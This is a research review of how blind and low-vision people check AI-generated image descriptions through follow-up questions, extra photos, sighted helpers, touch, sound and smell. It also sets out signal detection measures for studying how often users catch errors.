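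Li and colleagues found false information in only 4 of 68 answers to visual questions (5.9%), compared with 26% in the GPT-4o diary study. They used newer models and professionally shot clips, which are easier to interpret than a blind person's photo of a can. With so few errors, most follow-up questions would have gotten accurate answers anyway, so the creators' success with them is weak evidence of how well such questions expose a model's mistakes.

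### What a conversation costs

*Say It My Way* best shows how much effort these conversations take. The app produced a median of 160 words per diary interaction, about a minute of speech at an ordinary pace, though many screen-reader users listen faster. In the longest exchanges, it produced almost 1,400 words, or about nine minutes of speech.

The researchers sorted the 363 diary interactions into three groups. In 286 of them, participants got what they needed, typically in two rounds. In 53, they did not, and typically stopped after three rounds. The remaining 24 took 8 to 21 rounds, with mixed results. One woman needed ten rounds to find the ranch dressing in her refrigerator.

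Part of the effort came from the app's design. Users could not send a question with the first photo, so they had to listen to a general description before they could ask their question. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. Robinson describes a man who photographed his sausages about four times, asking each time whether they were done, though he wanted advice on how much longer to cook them.

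Some participants also broke a task into small questions to get more reliable answers. The woman with the bread dough called this "the only way" to be sure the answer was completely correct. Her method probably produced fuller answers. But answers about the same photo are not independent, and if the photo was too dark to show the dough properly, they could all have been wrong.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that participants in the GPT-4o diary study skipped follow-up questions in busy public spaces, where dictating to a phone was impractical.

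### Taking another photo

A new photo can expose errors caused by blur, glare or a label partly out of frame, because it gives the model new evidence. In *Say It My Way*, extra photos solved 66% of the cases in which the information was missing or unreadable in the first photo. The other cases could be frustrating. One woman tried many angles and distances with a bottle, and asked the app how to improve the picture, but never got a clear one. Another took three photos of a razor's box without capturing the instructions, then gave up. The app gave generic advice, such as making sure the room was well lit, when the usual problem was focus or framing.

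Some blind people check a description by taking several photos of the same object. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), who takes three or four pictures from different angles, explained, "If it says 'bottle' three times, then I believe it." This is a sensible way to catch random errors, but it doesn't catch systematic ones, such as a diet cola described as "cola" in every photo. Agreement on "bottle" also doesn't establish what the bottle contains.

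Users often assume that the photo is at fault. When Adnin and Das asked about inaccurate descriptions, all 19 participants first suspected that the image was poor or that something in it was hard to make out. With one sample photo, Be My AI kept swapping the items in a person's left and right hands. A participant wondered if the upload had reversed the picture, but it had not. People who explain errors this way may retake photo after photo without suspecting that the model makes the same mistake with all of them.

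### Trying another app or device

A second app can expose errors that only the first one makes. One of Alharbi's participants photographed a room, and TapTapSee and Seeing AI disagreed about whether it contained a clock or a hat. The disagreement was a useful warning, but the participant still couldn't tell which app was right, or whether either was. Another participant knew that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but couldn't check with Seeing AI because the buttons had symbols on them instead of words. Two apps may also agree only because they run on similar models.

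Checks that use a different kind of evidence are more informative. Another participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* first scans a can's barcode and, if it is for beans, checks whether the AI also describes the can as beans. Because a barcode identifies a product through a database rather than by how its label looks, it could show that a drink is diet cola even if every vision-language model called it "cola". This works only if the database lists the product, which is not guaranteed. One of Alharbi's participants, who shopped at a small Mexican store, reported spending six minutes looking for the barcode on a drink, which Seeing AI then failed to recognize.

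Another participant wanted to give family members the extension number of an office phone, and Be My AI read out a number. The participant called it as a test and reached the school counselor. Judging whether the number was plausible would not have exposed the error, since a wrong extension sounds as plausible as the right one. Other participants looked up unfamiliar brands online, or read letters from college with both a portable scanner and an app. Feeling a package or shaking a can likewise provides evidence from outside the picture.

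These checks take effort, and people have to remember the original answer while they do them. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) points out that checking a spoken answer usually requires another person, another device or another trip, and that "by then the answer is gone." At the time of Adnin and Das's study, Be My AI made this harder because users lost the conversation when they left it. One of Alharbi's participants wanted to save descriptions to compare them later. Saved descriptions would also make recurring errors easier to notice.

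### Asking a sighted person

A sighted person can look at the object itself and so catch omissions and errors that every app shares. Some of Alharbi's participants asked sighted people casually. After an app named the color of their shirt, one would also ask the driver of a paratransit service, which transports disabled people. For important matters such as medication labels and medical reports, participants in *Say It My Way* preferred sighted confirmation, or else compared several AI tools.

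One participant learned the technology's limits with the help of a sighted partner, and concluded that text recognition worked poorly on colorful packaging. Knowing this pattern is much more useful than having a single label corrected, because the participant then knows which packages to be careful with next time. Finding the pattern required a partner who could see both the text and the packaging around it.

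Dey and colleagues argue that sighted people's mistakes are usually easier to notice and correct than an app's. Someone who misreads a label may sound unsure, can look again, and can be held responsible for the mistake. An app may give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

The most obvious drawback of asking a sighted person is the delay, because that person has to be available. Li and colleagues note that blind creators who write audio description with a sighted partner have to work around the partner's schedule. Even a short wait may be too long for someone who is cooking.

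Asking someone to read a bank letter or a medical form can also mean giving up privacy. One of Alharbi's participants partly avoided this by asking their father where the amount due appeared on a utility bill. It was always in the same place, so the participant could then point the camera there and read it without showing the app the account number. Using an app still gives up some privacy, because the photo goes to a company. One participant interviewed by Dey and colleagues had been wary of photographing things such as a card, but found that "convenience kind of wins."

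Independence may be the hardest thing for users to give up. Participants in the same interviews valued not having to ask family and friends for every small thing. The app would have little point if someone else had to confirm every description, so users have a reason to leave descriptions unchecked. Adnin and Das found that even participants who were skeptical of generative AI tended to trust Be My AI's image descriptions, partly because they appreciated not having to seek sighted help.

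Most people compromise by saving sighted help for important questions. Dey and colleagues object that this requires users to know in advance which questions will be important. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* calls a human volunteer about documents or money when "the AI is acting weird". That works for erratic answers, but an app that misreads a banknote the same way every time gives no such sign.

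### What decides whether people check at all

Adnin and Das identified four factors that shape the decision to check:

- **Context** is what the information is for. Participants were more likely to check medical, financial, professional or public information than something for personal use.
- **Stakes** are the consequences of an error within that context. On a food package, an allergen or an expiration date matters more than the heating time.
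- **Verifiability** is how easily the person can check. A sighted user can glance at the picture, while a blind user may have to find someone who can see it.
- **Believability** is how right the answer sounds. Participants often skipped checking when nothing seemed "fishy".

These factors can conflict. A person may check a believable answer about medicine because the stakes are high, or accept a slightly odd description because nobody is around to ask. The researchers drew the factors from interviews and did not measure how much each one matters.

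Believability is the least trustworthy of the four, because it depends on the description itself. Adnin and Das argue that newer tools' long, detailed answers make wrong information more convincing. For example, Be My AI described the clouds and raindrops on one participant's raincoat as hearts and stars. Few people would check such an answer, because it was specific and plausible for a raincoat, and little depended on it.

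People are especially likely to miss a believable error that recurs. Suppose a man checks one in ten of the descriptions he hears, choosing those that sound odd or matter most. He will check when green beans are described as spark plugs, but he may never check when diet cola is described as "cola", because that never sounds odd. Checking more descriptions in the same way would not help him much. Checking a few at random, including some he had no reason to doubt, would help more, but the interviews do not mention anyone doing this.

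### The explanations people wanted

Alharbi and colleagues also asked what would make checking easier. Participants wanted to know what the camera had captured, ideally while they were still taking the picture. Seeing AI announced which edges of a page were visible, but users had to work out which way and how far to move the phone. Participants would have preferred a direct instruction, such as to rotate a bottle to the right when its text was cut off.

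Participants disagreed about whether confidence ratings would help. One, whose cat had been described as a rattlesnake, thought that "10% rattlesnake" would at least have been informative. Another said that with an accuracy figure for a scanned document, they would know when to stop and find a person to read it. A third preferred words such as "uncertain" or "possible", attached to the doubtful part of the document. But one participant had too much else to do to deal with ratings: "Either it's working or it's not working." Another objected that the app has no basis for an accuracy figure because it cannot compare its reading with the original. This objection has some force with systematic errors, since a model that always makes the same mistake may report high confidence every time.

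Several participants wanted to be able to challenge answers, as they would with a sighted person. If told that something is blue, they could ask whether it is dark or light blue. Conversational apps now allow this, though objecting doesn't always help, as the hiking pole example shows. Participants differed on how to report errors to developers. One suggested a short pop-up that users could skip. Another, who used Seeing AI constantly, said that a request after every scan would be maddening. A third thought companies should pay for such feedback through interviews or surveys. Reports from many users might reveal a recurring error that no single user would recognize as recurring, but only if some users noticed it.

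## How far can touch, sound and smell stand in for sight?

Touch, sound and smell give a blind person evidence from the object itself, so they can expose even a systematic error that every model shares. The slosh of a shaken can, for example, doesn't depend on what the models learned in training. But many errors concern details that can't be felt, heard or smelled.

### When another sense can expose an error

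A blind user can detect an error by touch, sound or smell only if the real thing feels, sounds or smells different from the thing described. The user also has to know how the described thing would feel, sound or smell.

Suppose a man's app describes a can of broth as diced tomatoes, and he shakes the can. Broth sloshes freely, while diced tomatoes shift with a dull thud. As an invented example, say he starts out 90% sure that the can holds tomatoes, and broth is the only alternative. If a can of broth sloshes freely in 95% of shakes and a can of tomatoes in 5%, he should be only about 32% sure of the tomatoes after hearing it slosh. If the app had instead confused two soups that slosh alike, he should still be 90% sure of its description, however often he shook the can.

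A sound that fits the description is weaker evidence, because it rules out only things that sound different. Canned pears and canned peaches both thud, so the survey respondent whose pears were described as "canned peaches" could not have told them apart by sound.

The table applies the principle to some typical errors. The verdicts come from reasoning, not from tests.

| Described as | Really | Best check by another sense | Does it expose the error? |
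|---|---|---|---|
| Diced tomatoes | Broth | Shake the can | Usually |
| Frozen chicken | Frozen shrimp | Feel the pieces through the bag | Usually |
| Turmeric | Garlic powder | Smell it | Yes, once the jar is open |
| Chicken soup | Mushroom soup in an identical can | Smell or taste it | Only after opening the can |
| 100 mg tablets | 200 mg tablets | Feel the tablets | Only if the two strengths differ in size or shape and the person knows both |
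| A blue shirt | A green shirt of the same make | None | No |
| "Platform 4" on a distant sign | "Platform 1" | None from that distance | No |
| A dog in a photo on a phone | A fox | None, since the glass feels the same | No |

Smell and taste often reveal an error too late, after the person has opened a can or eaten some of an allergen.

*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* uses "remappable" for properties, such as size and shape, that people usually learn about through sight but can also learn through another sense. No other sense can detect color, though a color-detecting device could measure it.

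Some differences are too small to feel by hand. Ordinary cola contains a lot of dissolved sugar, so a full can weighs slightly more than a can of diet cola. In a well-known classroom demonstration, the diet can floats in water and the ordinary one sinks. The man with the cola could therefore check an app that always outputs "cola" by putting his cans in a sink full of water.

Sometimes another sense answers the person's real question without checking the description. A woman who wonders whether her milk is still good may ask an app to read the date on the carton. Smelling the milk may tell her whether it has spoiled, even though it can't reveal that the app misread the date.

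### Searching for a button that did not exist

Touch should be most useful when someone is holding the thing described. For *Lost in Instructions*, Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 blind people about assembling, operating and repairing household products, then watched seven others do such tasks in a lab. The lab participants assembled a desk organizer and a ring light, and set and repaired a lamp timer and an alarm clock. They could use the manufacturer's manual and their usual AI tools, mostly Be My AI, which ran on GPT-4 at the time (June and July 2025). They had roughly four times as long as sighted testers had needed. The researchers excluded people with enough remaining sight to help them.

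Only one participant, a former carpenter, completed a task without help. He assembled the ring light in 10 of the 12 minutes allowed. If setting and repairing count as separate tasks, that is one success in 42 attempts, which matches the reported overall completion rate of 2.4%.

The rate of correct steps was better, even though the researchers counted every step after a mistake as wrong. Participants averaged 48% on the ring light, 11% on the desk organizer and 0% on the alarm clock. The ring light had five parts, all easy to tell apart by touch, and its manual gave one action per step. The organizer had 15 parts, three of which felt alike except for small details such as protrusions.

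The AI tools hallucinated in 64% of their responses, far more often than in the GPT-4o diary study. The two rates are not directly comparable, because assembly instructions contain many claims about parts, positions and movements, and the manuals relied heavily on diagrams.

Touch did little to help people detect several of these hallucinations, even though the products were within reach. An AI tool directed one of the women interviewed in the first stage to press a button that did not exist. She kept running her hands over the surface, convinced that she had missed it. "You start doubting yourself instead of the instructions," she told the researchers. Other interviewees described wasting a lot of time on invented steps or parts before realizing the mistake.

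She felt no button because there was none. But a single touch can confirm that a button exists, while ruling one out requires feeling the whole surface. Even then, the button might be flush with the panel, under a flap or on another side. A sighted person can take in a whole panel at a glance. She could also explain the missing button by a careless search, and as long as she believed that, the contradiction did not count against the AI. This kind of self-blame is a wider problem for trust in these systems.

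Sound has the same weakness. In the alarm clock task, an AI tool told participants to listen for a click that never came. The silence could have meant that the instruction was wrong or that they had not pressed hard enough. A sound can also carry too little information. One interviewee, following a video, heard the presenter's knob click but did not know which number the presenter had chosen.

Touch can even seem to confirm a false description. To compare a description with an object, a person must know which object it refers to, and the manuals identified parts by letters in a diagram. In one example from *Lost in Instructions*, ChatGPT wrongly described part A of a product as "a metal mesh". If the kit contains a mesh under another letter, someone who hears that description will feel for the mesh, find it and think she has part A. A participant assembling the organizer had a milder version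 of this problem. Be My AI had described part B as a rectangular panel, but she could feel a wooden panel and many rectangular meshes, so she had to ask which was part B.

When touch did reveal a mistake, it was often late. One interviewee assembling a utility cart thought at first that a part fitted. He called a sighted volunteer only when later parts felt wrong. The volunteer confirmed the mistake, and the interviewee had to start again.

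Participants were better at noticing when an answer strayed from the task. When one of them asked how to attach panels A and D, the AI gave instructions for panel F. Participants usually caught such errors and corrected them by asking again, because they could recognize the mismatch from the words alone, without examining the product.

The wording of a description strongly affects whether touch can check it. Users can't confirm or refute by touch that a button is red, for example. The AI tools occasionally gave useful cues, as when ChatGPT described part A of the organizer as a rectangular panel with an oval cut-out for a handle. But about 80% of responses relied on colors, labels or figure numbers, even when participants had explicitly asked for things they could feel.

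One interviewee suggested a better model instruction: "Rotate clockwise with light finger force until you feel one click". The interviewee added that a user who feels no click should back off and realign the part, which gives the absence of a click a definite meaning.

When participants asked for help, the experimenter gave them instructions of this kind, describing how each part feels, how to hold it and how to confirm each step. They then needed nearly 80% fewer clarifications than when they asked the AI tools again. Reddy and colleagues attribute the improvement to the structure of the instructions. That is plausible, but the experimenter could also see the product and knew how it fit together, so part of the improvement may have come from accurate information.

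Phones make it even harder to compare a description with what the hand feels. Tsutsui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes on the Palm*, point out that apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI require users to lift the phone with both hands to take a picture, which interrupts touch. They investigated a ring-shaped camera as an alternative for people exploring museum exhibits. A camera on the hand might let someone hear a description of a part while still feeling it, without having to remember one while attending to the other.

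### Exploring a photo by touch

A photo on a phone screen has no texture to feel, so touch exploration uses speech. A model detects the objects in the photo and draws an invisible box around each one. When the user moves a finger into a box, the app speaks its label. A person might hear "tree" at the top left, "dog" near the bottom and nothing between them.

Nair, Zhu and Smith (*ImageAssist*, 2023) built a typical system for exploring images by touch to study its difficulties. Double-tapping a table in a painting, for example, opened a second layer with the objects on the table. A continuous tone warned users when their finger slid off the table. Triple-tapping returned them to the whole picture, and the system announced how many areas they had not yet explored.

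According to earlier research that Nair and colleagues review, such systems give people a good sense of where things are and how large they are. This could help them detect errors by giving them more to compare with the caption. If a caption describes a child hugging a dog, but a user exploring the picture by touch finds the two at opposite edges, something is probably wrong.

In 2022, Anhong Guo's team at the University of Michigan presented ImageExplorer, an app that applies the idea to AI captions, as a way to encourage skepticism toward imperfect ones. *Beyond Being Accurate (2026)* summarizes the experiment as finding that blind participants became more skeptical of AI errors when they explored images in layers by touch than when they read captions. Guo makes a slightly stronger claim in the University of Michigan's *New apps for visually impaired users provide virtual labels for controls*,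 saying the app allows "more informed judgements of the accuracy" of captions. The university's *ImageExplorer*, a page for companies that might license the app, goes further and promises "independent verification".

The claim about skepticism is the easiest to accept, but skepticism alone is not an improvement. A person who distrusted every caption would catch every error but also reject every correct caption. Informed judgment requires users' doubts to increase more for wrong captions than for correct ones. To verify a caption independently, users need evidence from outside the system, which ImageExplorer does not provide. The licensing page attributes its touch layers to "multiple deep learning models".

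Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *ImageExplorer Deployment*, studied a version that combined several such models. One outlined the objects, services from Google and Amazon labeled them, and another model wrote short descriptions of parts of the picture. They all used the same photo, so blur or bad framing could cause errors in all of them at once.

The models can still make different mistakes. Suppose the caption mentions a man with a guitar, but the user, exploring by touch, finds a person and a tennis racket. As when two apps disagree, the user learns that something may be wrong but not which output to trust. The university's news article lists the sometimes conflicting information from ImageExplorer's tools among the details that need refinement, but these conflicts are the most useful thing the app offers for detecting errors. Replacing the separate models with a single newer one would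 probably reduce errors, but it would also make the caption and the touch layer more likely to share those that remained.

The news article also notes that the app labeled most tops as "shirts". A label that vague conflicts with the caption less often, but this doesn't make the caption more reliable. If the caption mentions a football jersey and the person is really wearing a pajama top, "shirt" fits both.

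A useful conflict helps only if the user finds it. Nair and colleagues had two totally blind men explore a Van Gogh painting, the cover of *Abbey Road* and a floor plan. Both swept the screen back and forth, lost track of where they were and missed parts of the pictures, even when they tried to find everything. The researchers had labeled the areas by hand, so the study tested how hard it was to search the pictures and did not examine errors in the labels. In a later study with nine blind and low-vision people, they added a menu that listed the areas and a beacon that guided the finger to a chosen one. Participants used the menu extensively, especially at the beginning and end, which suggests that they relied on a plain list for some of the information that touch was supposed to provide.

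Xu and colleagues studied how people used ImageExplorer outside the lab, after its release on the App Store. Over 12 months, 371 users uploaded 651 images and explored images 694 times, which made the study much larger than earlier evaluations of such tools, which were lab studies with few participants. But users uploaded fewer than two images each on average, far too few for most of them to learn which objects the app tends to get wrong.

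According to a summary of the study, users found 39.1% of the objects in the first layer and 30.3% of those in all layers. If users find contradictory objects as often as other objects, they would miss about six in ten contradictions in the first layer. In 57.9% of explorations, they used the app's text list instead of touch. They preferred touch for pictures of people, places and documents, where layout matters, and text for objects and animals.

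Captions were inaccurate 37.8% of the time for people who stopped using the app and 28.4% for those who continued. The people who stopped may have noticed the errors and given up. Or they may have left without identifying any errors, because photos that produce wrong captions may also produce vague or unhelpful ones.

### Tactile graphics and sound displays

Unlike a touchscreen, a raised-line drawing has lines that a finger can feel. People make tactile graphics like this with braille embossers and 3D printers, or show them on displays with a changeable surface. Nair and colleagues note that they are often expensive, hard to get and awkward to use.

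Whether a tactile graphic can expose an error depends on what it was made from. Suppose an AI description of an apartment wrongly puts the bathroom next to the kitchen. A blind user with a floor plan embossed from the architect's drawing can find the mistake by tracing the walls. If a model produced the raised lines from the same photo that it described, the plan may repeat the mistake in a form that feels more convincing.

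Sonification turns information into sound, such as a rising tone to represent rising sales. If the software takes the sales figures from the original spreadsheet, a listener can tell that an AI description of falling sales is wrong. If it estimates the figures from a picture of the chart, the tone and the description may share an error. Even with accurate figures, most listeners would notice a rise described as a fall, but few would hear the difference between 4.1% and 4.3%.

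*IMAGE* (Regimbal, Blum and Cooperstock, 2022) introduces a system designed to convert web graphics, including charts, maps and photographs, into sound, text and haptics (sensations such as vibration or resistance). A map may come with data about its streets, which software can turn into sound directly, but a photograph has no such data, so its contents must first be identified, which can introduce errors.

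A11yBoard (Zhang, 2023) avoids the recognition step more easily. It mirrors a digital artboard, such as a slide under construction, onto a touchscreen. As the user moves a finger across the screen, tones and speech convey what it touches. Drawing software generally stores the position and size of every object, so A11yBoard does not have to estimate them from a picture. A blind designer could use this information to check an AI tool's description of the same slide, at least for layout.

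People can also change objects so that they can tell them apart by touch. Two interviewees in *Lost in Instructions* rewrote product manuals in braille with help from sighted people they trusted, and recorded all the non-visual cues. The man with the two colas could ask a shop assistant which cans are diet and put a rubber band around each one. He would need sighted help once per purchase, but at home he could pick out a diet cola without asking the app.

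### What blind people know about how things look

A blind person may be able to check a description of a photo, a color or a distant scene only by judging whether it sounds plausible. That judgment depends partly on knowing what things normally look like. Psychologists have studied this knowledge, but their interest was in how people form concepts, not AI descriptions.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared how blind and sighted people categorized animals by color, size, height, shape and texture. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, the groups were similar overall, with some notable differences. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows. A blind user with the same knowledge as the blind participants would question a description of a cow larger than an elephant, but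 might accept one of a cow larger than a bear.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* also describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues on fruit and vegetables. Most blind participants named the colors accurately, though a small group did not. Yet blind participants did not use color when sorting the fruit and vegetables into groups. A listener who knows that bananas are yellow may therefore still miss a wrong color in a long description, because she doesn't normally use color to think about fruit. This is only a possibility, since nobody in the experiment listened to descriptions with errors in them.

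Blind users would probably find it harder to notice when a model confuses similar animals. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared how blind and sighted people judged the similarity of pairs such as a crow and a dove. The two groups agreed less on mammals than on places, and least on birds. Blind participants also tended to rate birds as more similar to one another than sighted participants did. Someone who thinks crows and doves are much alike would have less reason to object if a model described a crow as a dove, even after hearing more details about the bird.

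Blind people can also draw on knowledge unrelated to appearance. The participant who doubted that a guide dog was a Rottweiler did so because the breed rarely does that work. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* notes that experts and people who live close to nature also rely less on appearance and more on behavior and habitat when they compare living things. A blind birdwatcher might well reject the description "a dove" because of where the photo was taken or what the bird was doing.

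*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people share a great deal of knowledge about objects and animals, but that blind participants listed fewer perceptual features for animals. When asked to represent words with silent gestures, blind participants gestured as often as sighted ones for things they can handle, but less often for animals and for objects they can't handle. So knowledge of appearance and physical checks may well fail for the same things. A blind person is likely to know the shape of a cup from holding cups, and can also pick up the cup being described. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for a bird in a tree.

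These findings apply best to people who were born blind or lost their sight early, but many users of AI descriptions have years of visual memories. Eight of the 15 people Reddy and colleagues interviewed had begun to lose their sight at 17 or later. They may remember what a crow or a cola can looks like, although memories of packaging become less useful when companies redesign it.

Plausibility is a particularly poor guide when a model describes the usual version of an unusual thing. People blind from birth learn what many things look like from what others say and write. A vision-language model learns partly from the same kind of source, so it is likely to be biased toward many of the same expectations. If a model reports three stripes on an Adidas shoe that has four, a sighted person who also expected three can count the stripes, but a blind listener hears the number she would have guessed.

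## How can the ability to detect errors be measured?

A blind person who accepts a wrong description usually behaves the same way as one who accepts an accurate description. To measure which errors people catch, researchers therefore have to know whether each description is accurate and ask participants to judge every description, including the accurate ones. Few current study designs meet both requirements.

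### What each kind of study records

Hands-on tasks come closest to measuring the ability to detect errors. For *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) sent 15 grocery products to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. The products included Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, two flavors of LaCroix sparkling water, chicken broth and diced tomatoes. Participants photographed a product with an app the researchers had built, heard a label, and said whether it was correct and how certain they were. If the app said "Don't know", they took more photos until it gave a label. Each participant went through all the products twice, making 30 judgments in total.

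The participants could feel and shake the products, and the errors were real mistakes the app made on their own photos. The participants also judged correct labels, so the researchers could count false alarms as well as detected errors.

The drawback is that nobody controlled the errors. The app mislabeled an average of about seven of each participant's 30 photos, but the number and kind of errors varied. Someone whose app confused broth with tomatoes had an easier test than someone whose app confused the two colas. Participants also had a clue they wouldn't have at home, because they had heard the list of products and each product came up once per round. One participant realized the app was wrong only because it called both cans of LaCroix "apricot", which could have been correct in her own kitchen.

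Reddy and colleagues' assembly and repair tasks also produced natural errors, but the researchers mainly recorded their consequences, such as wasted effort, futile searching by hand and calls for human help. These records don't give a detection rate, because a person who asks for help may not know which statement was false.

Another design pairs a caption with a context that the person already knows. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, chose tweets whose automatic captions either matched the text or clashed with it. One New York Times tweet about gay rights in Italy had a caption about a person holding a tennis racquet, but the picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David. In an online experiment, 100 blind and visually impaired people rated ten tweets, four with captions that matched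 the text, four that clashed and two in between.

This design is inexpensive enough to run with many people, and it shows how they react when a caption sounds odd. But a caption can fit and still be wrong. One fitting caption described a bear swimming when the photo showed two otters, and another mentioned broccoli when the dish was pasta with pesto. Someone who trusted both and distrusted the tennis racquet caption would have distinguished plausible captions from implausible ones, but not correct captions from incorrect ones. Participants also rated how helpful and trustworthy the captions were, but these ratings can't be converted into a detection rate.

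Long descriptions make many claims, so they need a different approach. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) gave 15 blind participants up to four minutes per image to say aloud which parts of the description seemed unreliable. Two researchers then sorted these flags and checked the factual ones against the image.

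The published flag counts leave out the errors participants missed, so they don't show what share of the errors participants detected. Two justified flags could cover every error in a description or only a fifth of them. When participants heard a single description, 18 of their 23 factual flags were justified, but this measures only how often their flags were right. Flag counts are also hard to compare across conditions, because some conditions presented material from nine descriptions instead of one and so probably contained more errors to find.

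Diaries record errors in daily life. In the GPT-4o diary study, three researchers coded two participants' diaries together to agree on the standards, then divided up the rest, and one reviewed all the codes. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust on a five-point scale after each use, so trust can be compared with accuracy. But each rating covered a whole conversation, which might include one false answer among several good ones. Also, 105 of the 551 entries were incomplete, typically because the survey was missing.

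Low trust ratings in the diaries typically followed errors that participants discovered by acting on the answer or asking someone, and the same was true of low satisfaction ratings. One participant gave the lowest score after the app got an airplane seat number wrong, which caused confusion during boarding. If he had asked about the seat's color instead, he might never have learned that the answer was wrong, and his rating would have stayed high.

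Surveys and interviews capture only the errors that participants notice and report. Hong and Kacorri's participants described 20 person-app pairs. In six pairs, the person reported never encountering a misrecognition, and in nine, the person reported never verifying the output. Someone who never checks can miss errors and truthfully report having met none. People may also not report errors they notice if they blame their own photos, as participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* often did.

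People's reports of their own caution aren't a reliable measure either. MacLeod and colleagues observed six blind people in person, one of whom said she trusted the captions only 50% and had her daughter check photos before she shared them. But she said she would probably have just retweeted a photo of Hillary Clinton that was wrongly captioned as a skateboarder.

### Detection rate, false alarms and sensitivity

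If a study has a judgment for every description, right and wrong, it can calculate two rates. The detection rate, H, is the share of wrong descriptions that the user judges to be wrong. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct descriptions that the user judges to be wrong. H is misleading on its own because a user can raise it to 100% by rejecting every description, but doing so also raises F to 100%.

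Signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, combines the two. It applies whenever someone has to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as correct and incorrect image descriptions. In this model, each description arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong descriptions arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some errors sound natural and some accurate descriptions sound odd. The user says "wrong" whenever suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion.

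Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion of the two groups, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias is the position of the criterion:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the user can't tell wrong descriptions from right ones. The value of c is negative if the user tends to reject descriptions and positive if the user tends to accept them.

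In the invented example below, four users each judge 20 wrong and 20 correct descriptions. Because z(0) and z(1) are infinite, the calculation first applies a common correction, adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

| User | Errors caught | Correct descriptions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 | −1.98 |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 1.98 |
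| Even-handed | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Trusting | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1.47 | 0.73 |

The user who rejects every description catches every error, but she doesn't distinguish accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones, so the app is of no use to her. Of the last two users, the even-handed one catches 16 errors and the trusting one only 10, but they are almost equally good at telling accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones. The trusting user catches fewer errors because that user needs more reason to reject a description.

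This distinction affects which remedies would help. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in bias, so remedies aimed at sensitivity would fail. Similarly, a warning that makes blind users catch more errors may only have made them reject more descriptions, including accurate ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs.

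Hong and Kacorri use different terms from this report. They treat a correct label as the "positive" case, so their "false positive" is a wrong label that the participant accepted, which this report calls a missed error. Their "false negative" is what this report calls a false alarm.

d′ is independent of bias only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both correct and incorrect descriptions. Researchers need graded answers, rather than yes-or-no ones, to check whether this holds. Combining "correct" or "incorrect" with four levels of certainty, as in Hong and Kacorri's task, gives an eight-step scale. Researchers can place the cutoff between accepting and rejecting at any of seven points on this scale, and each cutoff gives a different pair of H and F. Plotting these pairs produces a curve, and the area under it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

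Extreme scores are another difficulty, because z(1) is infinite. *Grating haptic perception through touchscreen* (2025), which compared visually impaired and sighted people on a touch task, substituted 3.465 for z(1) and reported d′ values of 5.595 and 3.96. Both values depend on the number substituted.

Results from a test also don't carry over directly to daily life, where errors are rarer. Participants in *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) judged a balanced set of right and wrong answers. When half the answers are wrong, a user with an H of 0.8 and an F of 0.2 is right 80% of the time when she rejects an answer. If only one answer in ten is wrong, she is right just 31% of the time. She judges equally well in both cases, but in the second, most of her extra photos and phone calls would be unnecessary.

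For systematic errors, the worst weakness of d′ is that averaging across kinds of error can hide a kind that a person never detects. Someone who catches every confusion of broth with tomatoes but no confusion of diet cola with cola may have a respectable overall d′, even though their d′ for the colas alone would be about 0.

*What I See is What I Hear* (2026), an experiment on deepfakes, shows how large such a gap can be. It tested hearing people and people who were deaf or hard of hearing. When only the sound of a clip was fake, deaf participants confidently judged 68.2% of the fakes to be real, compared with 3.6% for hearing participants. Across all kinds of clip, only 17.7% of deaf and hard-of-hearing participants' confident judgments were wrong. Blind users may well have a similar gap for errors that only sight can reveal, and researchers will find it only if they report each kind of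 error separately.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers ask how confident a person is in each judgment, group the judgments by confidence, and work out what share of each group was right. Suppose someone is 90% sure of 50 judgments and gets 35 right (70%), 70% sure of 30 and gets 21 right (70%), and 50% sure of 20 and gets 10 right (50%). She is well calibrated at 50% and 70% confidence but overconfident at 90%.

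The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Here it is half of 20 percentage points, or 10 points. He and colleagues used this measure for the quality scores their system gave a model's explanations, but it works equally well for people.

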